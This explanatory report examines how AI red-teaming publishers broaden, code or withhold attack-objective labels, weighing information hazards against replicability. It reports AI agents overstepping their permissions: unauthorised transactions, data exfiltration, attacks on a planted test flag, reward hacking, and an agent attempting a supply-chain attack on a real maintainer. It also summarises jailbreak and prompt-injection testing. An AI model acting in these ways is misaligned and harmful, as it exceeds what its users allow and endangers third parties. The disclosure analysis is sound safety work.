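# Generalising sensitive attack-objective labels in published AI red-teaming results

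## What attack-objective labels are and why publishers change them

AI red teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses before malicious attackers do. The official US definition, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, is "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Developers often summarise the results in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. The summary has to name what the testers were trying to achieve. Sometimes the name alone would help an attacker, so the publisher uses a broader one.

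A bicycle shop might hire testers to see whether its customer chatbot would help a thief. One tester tries to get instructions for opening a lock of model Q with a common tool, R. The harmful result she is trying to obtain is the attack objective. She records it in her spreadsheet as "Opening Lock Q with Tool R", which is its specific label. If the shop's public report uses "Defeating a bicycle lock" instead, the shop has generalised the label by replacing it with a broader one that is still true of what she did.

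She words her request in ten ways and sends each version four times. A judge, either a person or a second AI model, finds usable instructions in 12 of the 40 replies. The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts, here 12/40, or 30%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates differ in what they count as one attempt. Readers can hardly interpret a rate without knowing what was counted. If seven of the ten wordings worked at least once in their four tries, the same replies give a rate of 70% when each wording counts as one attempt.

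Neither figure shows that a thief would be better off, since he might find the same instructions with a search engine. Uplift is the help a person gains towards causing harm, beyond what he could already get elsewhere. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express it as a ratio,

U = (performance of people with the AI) / (performance of people with ordinary tools only).

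If 4 of 20 volunteers open Lock Q with a search engine, and 6 of another 20 do so with the chatbot's help, then U = 0.30/0.20 = 1.5. If nobody succeeds unaided, the denominator is zero, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the infinite ratio as a sign of a new capability. They also observe that red-team reports rarely include the unaided baseline, so a high success rate beside an alarming label usually doesn't measure uplift. Other fields use "uplift" more loosely. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers on human performance apply it to any measurable gain from AI, harmful or not.

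### Where labels appear

Attack-objective labels appear most obviously in the first column of a results table, but they also appear in several other places. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), an early large study from the developer Anthropic, used more than one kind of label. Before each attack, testers typed a short description of what they planned to try. Reviewers later read 1,000 of the transcripts and gave each up to two of 20 topic tags, such as "Bullying & harassment". The tags became the axis labels of a bar chart showing attacks and successes, and the team also supplied tags as annotations in its public dataset. The paper also reproduces example conversations, and readers can work out from these what the tester wanted, even without a heading.

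It is easy to forget to generalise file names. If a shop prints "Defeating a bicycle lock" in its table but posts the raw results as "lockQ_toolR.csv", the general label protects nothing, because the file name identifies the lock and the tool.

A label can be broad even if no one has hidden anything. Ganguli and colleagues created their tags for analysis, using existing lists of harms, industry moderation guidelines and what they found by reading the 100 most harmful conversations. Reviewers still tagged many transcripts as "Other".

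### Four operations on a label

A publisher who does not want to print "Opening Lock Q with Tool R" has four options, which reports do not always distinguish. This is a working division, not an adopted standard.

| Operation | Label in the public table | Result in the public table |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Opening Lock Q with Tool R | 12 of 40 |
| Generalise | Defeating a bicycle lock | 12 of 40 |
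| Replace with a neutral code | Objective 7 | 12 of 40 |
| Substitute a stand-in task | Opening practice lock T | 18 of 40, from a different test |
| Suppress | (no row) | (none) |

Generalising a label preserves the kind of harm but removes the particulars. A reader who sees only "Lock Q", for example, cannot tell whether that lock secures half the bicycles in the city or went out of production years ago. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has generalised details in much the same way when writing up covert security tests.

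A neutral code keeps each objective distinct, so a reader can follow Objective 7 from one version of the chatbot to the next, and anyone who holds the key can recover the original label. Readers without the key can't tell how severe an objective is, since Objective 7 could be either theft or rudeness to a customer.

With a stand-in task, the change comes earlier, in the test itself. The testers ask about a practice lock sold to hobbyists instead of Lock Q, and the printed label accurately names that task. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend such proxies where a direct test would be unethical or unsafe, but warn that performance on a proxy does not always predict performance on the real task. They recommend that researchers measure how similar the tasks are, and show that the proxy predicts results on similar tasks before extending the findings to dissimilar ones. Their example of a passing mark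 is an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, meaning that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in results not used to fit the prediction. This is a modest threshold, and a proxy could meet it with most of the variation still unexplained. A publisher cannot make this substitution after the test, because a table that reports 12 successes against Lock Q under "practice lock T" is false.

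Suppression means leaving out the label, the result or both. Ganguli and colleagues blanked a name and street address in one printed conversation, although they had checked that the address matched no real place. The biosecurity article *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* deliberately omits citations from one paragraph, on the argument that every new link to an already public hazard makes dangerous detail easier for everyone to find. Suppression gives attackers the least usable information, but it also leaves honest readers unaware that there was a test, unless the publisher adds a redaction notice, a statement of what it has withheld or generalised and why.

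### What an attacker can learn from a label

The vocabulary for this comes from philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom classifies these hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard lies in specific detail, such as the blueprint of a weapon. An idea hazard arises when the general idea is enough for a well-prepared developer to act on. Sometimes merely demonstrating that something is possible makes it more likely that someone will repeat it. An attention hazard can exist even when the idea and data are already public, because an adversary must search among countless ways of doing harm, and pointing out the potent ones shortens that search.

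Bostrom's distinctions apply fairly easily to test reports, though he was not writing about them. The short label "Opening Lock Q with Tool R" poses little data hazard because it omits where to put the tool and how hard to push. It poses an idea hazard if few people knew that Tool R works on Lock Q. It poses an attention hazard in nearly every case, since the reader learns that professional testers, with hundreds of locks to choose from, thought this one worth their time. The figure of 12 in 40 also demonstrates that the chatbot will supply the instructions if a customer keeps asking. Longer forms of label, above all the example prompt and the dataset field that holds a tester's full request, add detailed data, so an objective that is tolerable on a chart axis can be dangerous in an appendix.

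*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical cases of attention hazards. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan took this as a sign that they thought such weapons useful, and began its own programme. American concern about bioterrorism later prompted Al-Qaeda to start one. In both cases, an organised adversary responded to a prominent official signal, and a row in a system card is much less prominent. The cases show that the mechanism exists, but not how strong it is for labels.

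Concealment can attract attention too. Bostrom writes that an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. He gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues add that secrecy imposed late tends to draw attention to the approaches the experts fear. Readers who see a single blacked-out row in an otherwise plain table may likewise infer that it hides something valuable.

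### The case for keeping the specific label

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, describes the choice as a trade-off in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. Fuller reporting lets other researchers replicate and compare studies, and it gives the public more reason to trust the results. But it may also create information and attention hazards by making people aware of how they might misuse AI.

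General labels make success rates harder to interpret and compare. Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which has a definite meaning only once the testers have fixed the criteria for success, the distribution of goals from which they draw their prompts, and the conditions of the attack. A general label obscures the goals and often the criteria as well. Suppose a second shop also reports on "Defeating a bicycle lock" and gets 60% where the first got 30%. Outsiders can't tell whether the second shop's chatbot is weaker or its testers asked about easier locks.

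Readers also have reason to judge success for themselves. In the study by Ganguli and colleagues, the original tester and three reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had worked, even with the whole transcript in front of them. Their agreement on a five-point scale was 0.32 by Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, and rose only to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure. A reader who sees only "Defeating a bicycle lock: 30%" cannot judge whether the attacks counted as successes really worked.

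Repeating the test is even harder. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that many red-teaming campaigns take place in private and end in brief summaries that nobody can reproduce. Lewis and colleagues describe a case from biology that shows the harm this may do. In 2013 researchers reported a new subtype of a bacterial toxin that, they said, existing antitoxins did not neutralise. The journal let them withhold its genetic sequence, so fewer groups could work on a countermeasure. When other laboratories received samples, their results contradicted the original findings on both how different the sequence was and whether antitoxins worked. The alarm had been at least partly mistaken, and the secrecy had made it harder to check. Those researchers withheld data, though, which is much more than a name, so a publisher who generalises a label and changes nothing else should expect to lose less.

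The Forum recommends matching the level of detail to the reader. Its three disclosure tiers, or classes of reader, are the public, trusted expert networks, and the parties directly responsible for safeguarding against the risk. A public report on a benchmark, for instance, should name the general scientific domain and include one example question, with any hazardous item (such as the name of a virus) redacted. The tier can also depend on the result. If a finding exposes an exploitable weakness, the Forum would keep it out of public reports until the developer has fixed the weakness.

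### Other motives for leaving things out

Hazard is one of four common motives for withholding, and from outside the other three can look just like it.

Developers keep test questions private so that later models do not train on them and then score well on material they have already seen. This is a good reason to hide the exact wording of prompts but a poor reason to hide labels, because seeing a label such as "Opening Lock Q with Tool R" barely helps a model on the test.

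Firms also protect trade secrets. Bostrom lists this risk separately as the intellectual property hazard, in which a competitor weakens a firm's position by obtaining its knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum likewise distinguishes evaluation material that is too sensitive to release from proprietary material, such as a benchmark a company has built for itself. The secret is usually a method or a dataset, which a publisher could protect while printing every objective in full.

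Fear of embarrassment is the hardest motive to distinguish from concern about hazards, because a company worried about attackers and a company worried about headlines will both want the vaguest wording beside their worst results. Bostrom defines an embarrassment hazard as the risk of distress or reputational damage when awkward facts about oneself come out. One rough sign of this motive is that the new wording makes the finding sound milder. A publisher that fears attackers has reason to obscure which safeguard failed, but little reason to obscure that one failed, or how often, so embarrassment is the likelier explanation for milder wording. Bostrom takes information hazards seriously, but he grants that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy, and that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

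### The missing norms of 2022

Ganguli and colleagues weighed several of these motives when deciding whether to release their 38,961 recorded attacks, and they published the considerations on both sides. They favoured release because the data would help others build safety classifiers and study how attacks work, and because it was expensive to collect, with at least $60,000 paid to crowdworkers alone. However, malicious actors might exploit weaknesses it exposed in deployed systems, or use it to train deliberately harmful models. They also listed the risk that people would pick out nasty examples and cause Anthropic bad press.

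They released the data and were open about how they had decided to do so. They wrote that most organisations that red-team their systems have "strong counter-incentives to share their findings", and they expected the problem to grow as more capable systems produced worse results. The research community lacked shared norms for releasing such findings. Before the release, they consulted academic experts and representatives of three other companies, who on balance thought it would help. They otherwise decided largely alone, and would have preferred to discuss the decision in a neutral forum. Reporting standards have since begun to provide shared norms. The Frontier Model Forum's tiers are one attempt, though they cover only biological evaluations and the Forum calls them preliminary.

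## How specific the labels in current reports are

One of the broadest labels in use in late 2026 is "CBRNE", which stands for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and one of the narrowest is "Firefox 147", a version of a web browser. Publishers tend to give chemical and biological objectives broad labels. They usually give more detail about cyber attacks and the misbehaviour of AI agents, which are systems that take actions on a computer as well as answering questions. Both patterns have exceptions, and publishers don't always report a separate result for a narrow label.

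### The labels side by side

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses both kinds of label. It describes its fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's training to refuse, as spanning "biological, violence, and cybersecurity risks". For agents working in simulated offices, it names seven harmful outcomes and gives a rate for each.

Anthropic names its cyber tests individually in the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Their successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out in November and share one underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes biology results from the 5.2 system card. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives an earlier example of Anthropic's wording, in its account of a trial of how far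 the company's models help people plan to acquire a biological weapon.

Outside testers publish labels too. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers biology, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers cyber attacks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) compare dozens of models on common tests. The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates leading models, covers a cyber test in which agents targeted real people and organisations. On his weblog, Willison quotes the figures from AISI's technical paper.

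| Publisher | Label as printed | What it identifies | Result that goes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | "CBRNE" | Five kinds of weapon | Part of a composite score |
| Gray Swan | "Chemical Misuse Safeguards" | One kind of weapon | One rate per model |
| OpenAI | "biological" | A subject area | Share of attacks refused |
| Anthropic | "bioweapons acquisition" | A stage in a weapons plot | Expert grades for written plans |
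| Mowshowitz, quoting Anthropic | "bacteriophage scenario" | A research topic | 13 of 16 participants thought the task impossible in the time without the model |
| SecureBio | "Advanced Screening Evasion" | A safeguard to get past | 69.8% |
| Irregular | "Network Attack Simulation" | A type of attack | 100% average success |
| Anthropic | "Firefox 147" | A product and its version | A separate evaluation |
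| OpenAI | "Unauthorized transactions" | A harmful action | 6.8% |
| AISI | "unsanctioned agent behaviour" | Action outside the agent's permission | 19 instances in 122 attempts |

None of the labels in the table identifies both a target and a means of attack, as the bicycle shop's "Opening Lock Q with Tool R" did. "Firefox 147" identifies a target but not what might be wrong with it, and "Network Attack Simulation" identifies an activity but no particular network. The narrowest label is not necessarily the most useful to an attacker, who already knows that browsers are worth attacking. "Advanced Screening Evasion" is less exact but draws attention to something fewer people will have thought about.

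### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan, which develops red-teaming tools, keeps the tracker as a public record of how leading models perform on safety tests. In early December 2026, it held 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks, sorted into nine risk areas. One area covers chemical misuse and another biological misuse, with 54 models in each. Their descriptions on the tracker's front page differ by one word. Both describe single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks that seek help with weapons, scored by the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

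| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |

Reward hacking, the third column, means that an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task.

These figures are most useful for comparing models within a column. Gemini 4 Neon's chemical safeguards broke about four times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra's, and its biological safeguards about twice as often. Comparisons between columns are much less reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra's biological rate is double its chemical rate, perhaps because its biological safeguards are weaker, or perhaps because the biological requests were milder and so more likely to be answered. Readers can't tell which from the two labels.

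Each rate is also an average over an unstated mix of objectives. Suppose a chemical benchmark contained 20 objectives with equal numbers of attempts. A rate of 1.4% could mean that every objective succeeded 1.4% of the time, or that one succeeded 28% of the time and the other 19 never did. In the second case, the model would have one serious weakness, which its developer could look for and repair. The front page describes the reward hacking rate as the mean of 25 scenarios, but the entries for the two weapons categories give no such count.

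Gray Swan appears to count attempts in two different ways on the same site. It also runs the Arena, a series of public competitions in which people try to break anonymous models, and there it counts every user message as an attempt. In the November 2026 competition, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% per attempt. The rate for individual models ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%, and only about a quarter of the participants broke any model. The 2.8% may not be comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.9% for biological misuse, because the benchmark's description suggests that it counts a whole multi-turn attack as one attempt.

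Gray Swan says it keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. That policy covers all its custom benchmarks, including the one for ordinary cheating, so it isn't evidence that the company broadened its weapons labels to protect the public. Publishing a request for help with a chemical weapon could well be hazardous too, but Gray Swan doesn't make that argument on its front page. The testers may use more specific labels internally than "Chemical Misuse Safeguards", or that may be what they have always called the benchmark.

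### Chemical and biological labels

Publishers divide these categories differently. Gray Swan separates chemical from biological misuse, whereas OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a single heading for "Biological and Chemical Capabilities". Artificial Analysis groups both with three other kinds of weapon. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes Fable's protections as "cybersecurity and biology safeguards". Anyone comparing chemical results across all four would first have to separate the categories that three of them combine.

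Labels are sometimes broad simply because their purpose doesn't require more detail. Artificial Analysis took its labels from a risk taxonomy it developed with NVIDIA, Microsoft and other partners for businesses choosing between models. It deliberately started with harms that almost everyone condemns. "CBRNE" is about the right level of detail for these businesses, and finer categories would be of little use to them.

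Anthropic also uses labels that convey severity without naming any weapon. Its thresholds for chemical and biological risk depend on who a model could help and how much. According to MCNAIR, which reviewed the assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic already treats that model as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with basic technical backgrounds. The assessment for the higher threshold, CB-2, is therefore about whether a model could stand in for expert researchers or substantially speed up their work. A reader who knows no biology can see that the second threshold is more serious, which a neutral code such as "Objective 7" would not show.

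The Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 card uses another type of label. As Mowshowitz quotes it, Anthropic gave participants a "bacteriophage scenario" or a "rare-earth scenario" to work on with Mythos 5.2. Bacteriophages are viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

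Both names describe fields of research rather than weapons, so these are probably stand-in tasks. The figures are unusually detailed for biology, but they are based on what participants and graders believed would have happened without the model. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of CB-2, but he complains that outsiders can't tell what number would have crossed the threshold, a problem that more specific labels would not solve.

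*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test by Sequitur Research, which measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone. The testers asked it to modify the DNA of "three benign proxy organisms". The word "proxy" makes clear that these organisms stand in for others, and "benign" that the test itself was harmless. The phrase adds few words and does not identify the organisms of real concern.

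A broad label can also accompany a well-described experiment. In the 2025 trial, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans on the key steps of the process, and the group with Claude scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. Anthropic named no agent and did not list the steps, but readers can still judge uplift by comparing the two groups. Anthropic calls such text-based trials imperfect proxies for real attacks because they leave out practical skill, access to materials and persistence.

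SecureBio, an independent evaluator, is the clearest exception to the pattern of broad biological labels. It calls one of its tests "Advanced Screening Evasion" and says the test measures whether an agent can get past the screening of commercial DNA orders. It also publishes results for this single objective. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored 69.8%, and the equivalent version of GPT-6 Astra scored 72.8%.

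The more worrying result was that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of the requests, although earlier models tested before release had refused all of them. SecureBio tested this version with the biological classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous exchanges) switched off, so only the model's own training could make it refuse. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. SecureBio published its report on 2 December, after the repair and about two weeks after the model's release. The Frontier Model Forum recommends this order for exploitable weaknesses, and following it probably made the specific label easier to justify. Versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the public never had access to the weakness in the form SecureBio measured.

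Some biology headings are even narrower, but they name capability tests, not attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) has sections called "SHP2 Protein Function Prediction" and "Phage-plasmid Co-evolution". These tests measure how well a model does a scientific task, so their headings are little evidence of how OpenAI would label an attack objective.

### Cyber and agent labels

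Cyber reports more often give a separate result for each kind of attack. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% success in "Network Attack Simulation", against 94% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% in "Vulnerability Research and Exploitation", against 85%. In "Evasion", Astra averaged 52% and Sol 51%. If the report had given only the average of the three categories, 84% against about 77%, readers could not have told that Evasion had barely improved.

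OpenAI sometimes describes a cyber finding by giving the exact result and the kind of target without naming the product. In explaining why Astra met the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, OpenAI writes that the model built an attack that escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also writes that the model went from an ordinary account to full control of "a hardened operating system". Gooding writes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra's discoveries in browsers and operating systems included zero-days, which are flaws that the software's makers have had no time to fix. Naming the product would be riskier for such a flaw than for an established benchmark, which may be why OpenAI's wording is broader than Anthropic's "Firefox 147".

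The data company Scale AI uses finer cyber categories than most. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) sorts prompts by which of eight capabilities the attacker wants, including reconnaissance, exploitation and data theft. Testers also have 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. In September 2026, Scale tested six models on 1,849 human-written prompts. Another AI model marked a response as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst performer, an open-weight model, produced violations on 44% of prompts. Every closed model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%. These headline rates cover the whole prompt set, so they don't show which categories each model failed in.

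Oathout and colleagues also argue that the topic of a request is a poor guide to its harm. An explanation of how ransomware works and a working piece of ransomware have the same topic, but only the ransomware can lock a hospital's files. Scale therefore scores each conversation twice. Graders first judge what the user asked for from the prompt alone, so that the response does not influence their judgement of the request. They then judge how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. A user who receives working code only has to find a target, but one who receives an explanation must also write the code.

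The two scores together decide whether a finding is critical, high or medium. A working scanner is a medium finding if the user asked to check his own code, and a critical one if he named a target. Scale calls the second score "capability uplift", though it involves no comparison with people working unaided. A public label based on this scheme could show why a finding is critical without identifying the target, as in "Working scanner supplied for use against a named target".

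Agent tests have some of the most detailed descriptions. In OpenAI's simulated offices, GPT-6 Astra produced a harmful outcome 3.4% of the time, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate was 6.8% for unauthorised transactions, 4.3% for data exfiltration (sending out information without permission), and zero for destructive action, service disruption, weakened security and circumvented restrictions. A developer who saw only the 3.4% would not know that most of Astra's harmful outcomes involved money and data. When OpenAI gave Astra a policy on when to ask for the user's approval, as it does by default, the overall rate fell slightly to 3.0%.

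OpenAI also explains how some of these tests work. One test used very difficult hacking exercises, in which a model proves its success by retrieving a hidden "flag". OpenAI planted a second flag in the surrounding test infrastructure, which a well-behaved model should leave alone even if it keeps failing the exercise. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted flag in 55.4% of cases, and Astra in none. Another laboratory could build a similar test from this description. OpenAI cautions that Astra's result covers only two planted services in unusually hard exercises. Readers can understand this limit because they know what the exercises were.

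These failures involve no outside attacker, whereas in a prompt injection an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. Gray Swan ran 1,810 such attacks against Astra, and OpenAI lists their aims as data theft, data destruction, system compromise and unauthorised financial transactions. The result is a single figure for all these aims, an estimated 8.5% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent objectives are labelled more fully than the tracker's weapons categories, but the results are no more detailed. The figure also covers 15 attempts, so it is not comparable with the tracker's rates for a single attempt.

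AISI called its incident "unsanctioned agent behaviour", a broad label based on lack of permission, but it also describes what happened. It was testing agents with open internet access and some safety filters disabled when they took sustained action against real people and organisations. According to the technical paper that Willison quotes, AISI found 19 instances across 122 attempts at two cyber challenges. In the most serious instance, the agent Mythos 5 decided on a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches a target through software the target relies on. It opened an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and approached the maintainer of an open-source project. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

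That account identifies the model, the type of attack and the type of victim, so readers lose little from its broad title. A single attempt might contain more than one instance, though, so 19 instances in 122 attempts does not necessarily mean that 16% of attempts contained one.

AISI has also labelled cyber tasks by difficulty. Oathout and colleagues cite its finding that models completed 9% of "apprentice-level" tasks in late 2023 and 50% two years later. The label shows how much skill the model has replaced without identifying the target.

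### Why the two groups differ

Oathout and colleagues give the most direct explanation for treating cybersecurity differently. They write that in most areas of AI safety, most people who ask for dangerous detail should not have it, but in cybersecurity, defenders need the same knowledge as attackers. A security team uses a port scanner to find and close open ports in its network, and a criminal can use the same scanner to find a way in. Attackers can also get answers from freely available models, so refusing to explain a port scanner mainly inconveniences the developer who asked.

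They offer this as a reason for models to answer cyber questions, but it also applies fairly well to labels. Reading that a model can break out of a browser helps defenders see what to protect, without giving attackers a goal they didn't already have. Biology differs only in degree. Anthropic lets biomedical research organisations apply for Mythos 5.2 because they have legitimate uses for help that Fable's safeguards block. Some readers of a biological label are also defenders, including the firms that screen DNA orders.

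The size of the possible harm is a stronger reason for caution in biology. In its 2025 article, Anthropic says it focuses on biological weapons because a successful attack could have unusually severe consequences, as a virus could spread far beyond its first target. It adds that cheaper DNA synthesis and easier access to laboratory equipment have lowered some of the material barriers. Anthropic was justifying its tests and safeguards, not its choice of labels, but a publisher who accepts the argument has reason to make biological labels more general as well.

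Developers' capability ratings do not explain why cyber labels are more specific than biological and chemical ones. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity but only "High", the lower threshold, for biological and chemical capability. If developers used vaguer labels in areas where a model was more dangerous, the cyber labels would be the vaguer ones.

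Reports on agents may publish labels such as "Unauthorized transactions" and "Destructive action" simply because the labels are not sensitive. Anyone could think of these harms, and knowing that an agent sometimes spends money without permission does not help a stranger make it do so. The sensitive part of an injection attack is the hidden instruction, which the label does not include.

### What publishers state about withholding

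Some publishers explain what they have withheld or replaced. Gray Swan gives its reason for keeping test items private, and OpenAI describes its organisms as proxies. OpenAI based another test in the GPT-6.2 card, as Turner quotes it, on 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section headed "Redaction scope and transparency", which it lists among the changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for managing the risks of more capable models.

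These statements concern private data, a substituted task and a general redaction policy. A publisher that generalised a label would have to disclose something else, for instance that "chemical misuse" replaces several narrower objectives and that the results are unchanged. Without such a notice, readers cannot distinguish a label that was broadened for safety from one that was broad to begin with, like the topic tags that Ganguli and colleagues devised for their own analysis.

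## Deciding which labels are too specific to publish

A publisher can sort most labels by asking four questions in this order:

1. Does the label name an idea that is not already public?
2. Beside a high success rate, does it show attackers what works?
3. Does the name of the model show them where to get it?
4. Would defenders lose anything if the label were broader?

Defenders' needs are considered last because a label that doesn't help attackers can stay as it is. This order is a working procedure and has not been adopted as a standard. It draws on guidance for dangerous biology and AI benchmarks, which was not written for attack-objective labels.

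### From the idea to the model

Lewis and colleagues write that information is highly hazardous only if it adds significantly to the capacity for harm that is already widely available. Many harmful projects need several pieces of information, and the piece that is hardest to discover is the most dangerous to publish. A bicycle thief, for example, has to know which locks are weak, which tool opens them and how to use it. The label "Opening Lock Q with Tool R" gives thieves the one thing they are missing if they all own Tool R and already use it well, but it gives them very little if the hard part is learning to use the tool, which takes weeks of practice.

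Publishing a success rate with a label reveals more than the label alone. Suppose the shop tests 20 combinations of lock and tool, all already described in locksmiths' manuals. The chatbot always refuses 19 of the requests but answers the one about Lock Q in 12 of 40 attempts. A table of all 20 labels with their rates would show a thief which request to try, even though none of the labels is new. Without the rates, the list would be much less useful to him.

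He also needs to know which chatbot to ask. The Frontier Model Forum advises against drawing undue attention to especially vulnerable models, meaning those that are good at producing harmful information and have inadequate safeguards. This is hard to do in a system card, which names the model in its title, so the publisher has to change the label instead. A benchmark of several models can instead pool its results. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models for the industry consortium MLCommons. They published an overall grade for each model but pooled the results for each category of harm across all eight, so readers can see how often the models as a group failed in a category, but not which model to ask.

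The two sources differ over vulnerable models that anyone can already use. The Forum would name them so that outside security experts can help fix the problem. Maple and colleagues worry more about such cases, at least for open-weight models, because people download and run their own copies and no one can patch them all. Naming a vulnerable model is therefore easier to justify when someone can fix it.

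Lewis and colleagues suggest disclosing information in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones. The shop can telephone the maker of Lock Q, so the maker loses nothing if the public table says only "Defeating a bicycle lock". The lock's owners do lose something, because the shop can't telephone them. Well-meaning people who might stumble on the same danger are even harder to reach. Lewis and colleagues describe a 2001 Australian experiment that unexpectedly made an animal virus more dangerous. The Australian government judged publication safer, largely because another laboratory might otherwise make a similar change without realising what it could produce. Other experts thought publishing the result only endangered the public.

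### The Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 guidance is still the most detailed on who should see which information. The Forum's *Publications* page lists no revision up to the end of July 2026. The Forum's default is to share information with a wider group only when there is high confidence that it will not create an information or attention hazard there.

| Tier | Readers | What belongs there | What belongs there unless the results suggest otherwise |
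|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Everyone | Research question; scientific domain; outline of methods; full methods and results for public benchmarks; participants' backgrounds; limitations | Models tested; example tasks; method of analysis; main findings |
| 2. Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors, third-party facilitators | Detailed methods | Fully specified threat models; detailed interpretation of results; outline of how testers enhanced the model |
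| 3. Private | Those responsible for safeguarding against the risk, such as the developer | Training data; private datasets | Specific weaknesses of a model |

In the public tier, a report may name the scientific domain, such as biology, and, at a high level, the sub-domain, such as virology. It may also include a redacted example question from the benchmark. For instance, a question about why an experiment with virus X failed would no longer name the virus. Readers could still see that the benchmark tests troubleshooting and roughly how hard the questions are.

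The Forum doesn't say which tier an attack-objective label belongs in, so placing one takes some interpretation. A general label is close to a domain or sub-domain, so it fits the public tier. A specific label that gives both target and means is part of a threat model, which describes who might attack, how, and why. The Forum would share fully specified threat models only with trusted contacts, and would keep them mostly private if the potential harm were very great. A publisher who also reveals which model failed and which wording got past it is disclosing a specific weakness, which should go only to people who can act on it.

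The Forum would allow wider sharing of a weakness once the developer has patched it, or after a set time, such as 12 months. That rule suits a flaw in a safeguard, but it suits a new idea for causing harm much less well, because patching one chatbot does not make Lock Q stronger. If the publisher broadened a label because the idea was new, the label should therefore stay broad after the patch.

### How the result can change the answer

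Eight of the 18 items in the Forum's scheme may change tier depending on the results. For example, naming the models tested is normally good practice, but the Forum would withhold the name of a model with an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. According to a footnote, the sub-domain may also change tier, although the main table does not mark it as dependent on results.

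The same label may be safe to publish after a failed attack and unsafe after a successful one. If the chatbot refuses all 40 requests about Lock Q, a thief who reads "Opening Lock Q with Tool R: 0 of 40" learns that the testers thought the method worth trying and that this chatbot won't help him. If it answers 12 of them, he learns from the same row that he can get help from this chatbot.

A label can be too specific to publish even if the attack failed. If the label contains a new idea, publishing it reveals that idea whatever the attack's success rate. The failure also applies only to the model tested, at the time of testing. Lewis and colleagues advise publishers to consider how hazardous information will become as techniques get cheaper, and a label that was harmless when the attack had a 0% success rate this year may be useful to someone with next year's model.

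### What a missing label gives away

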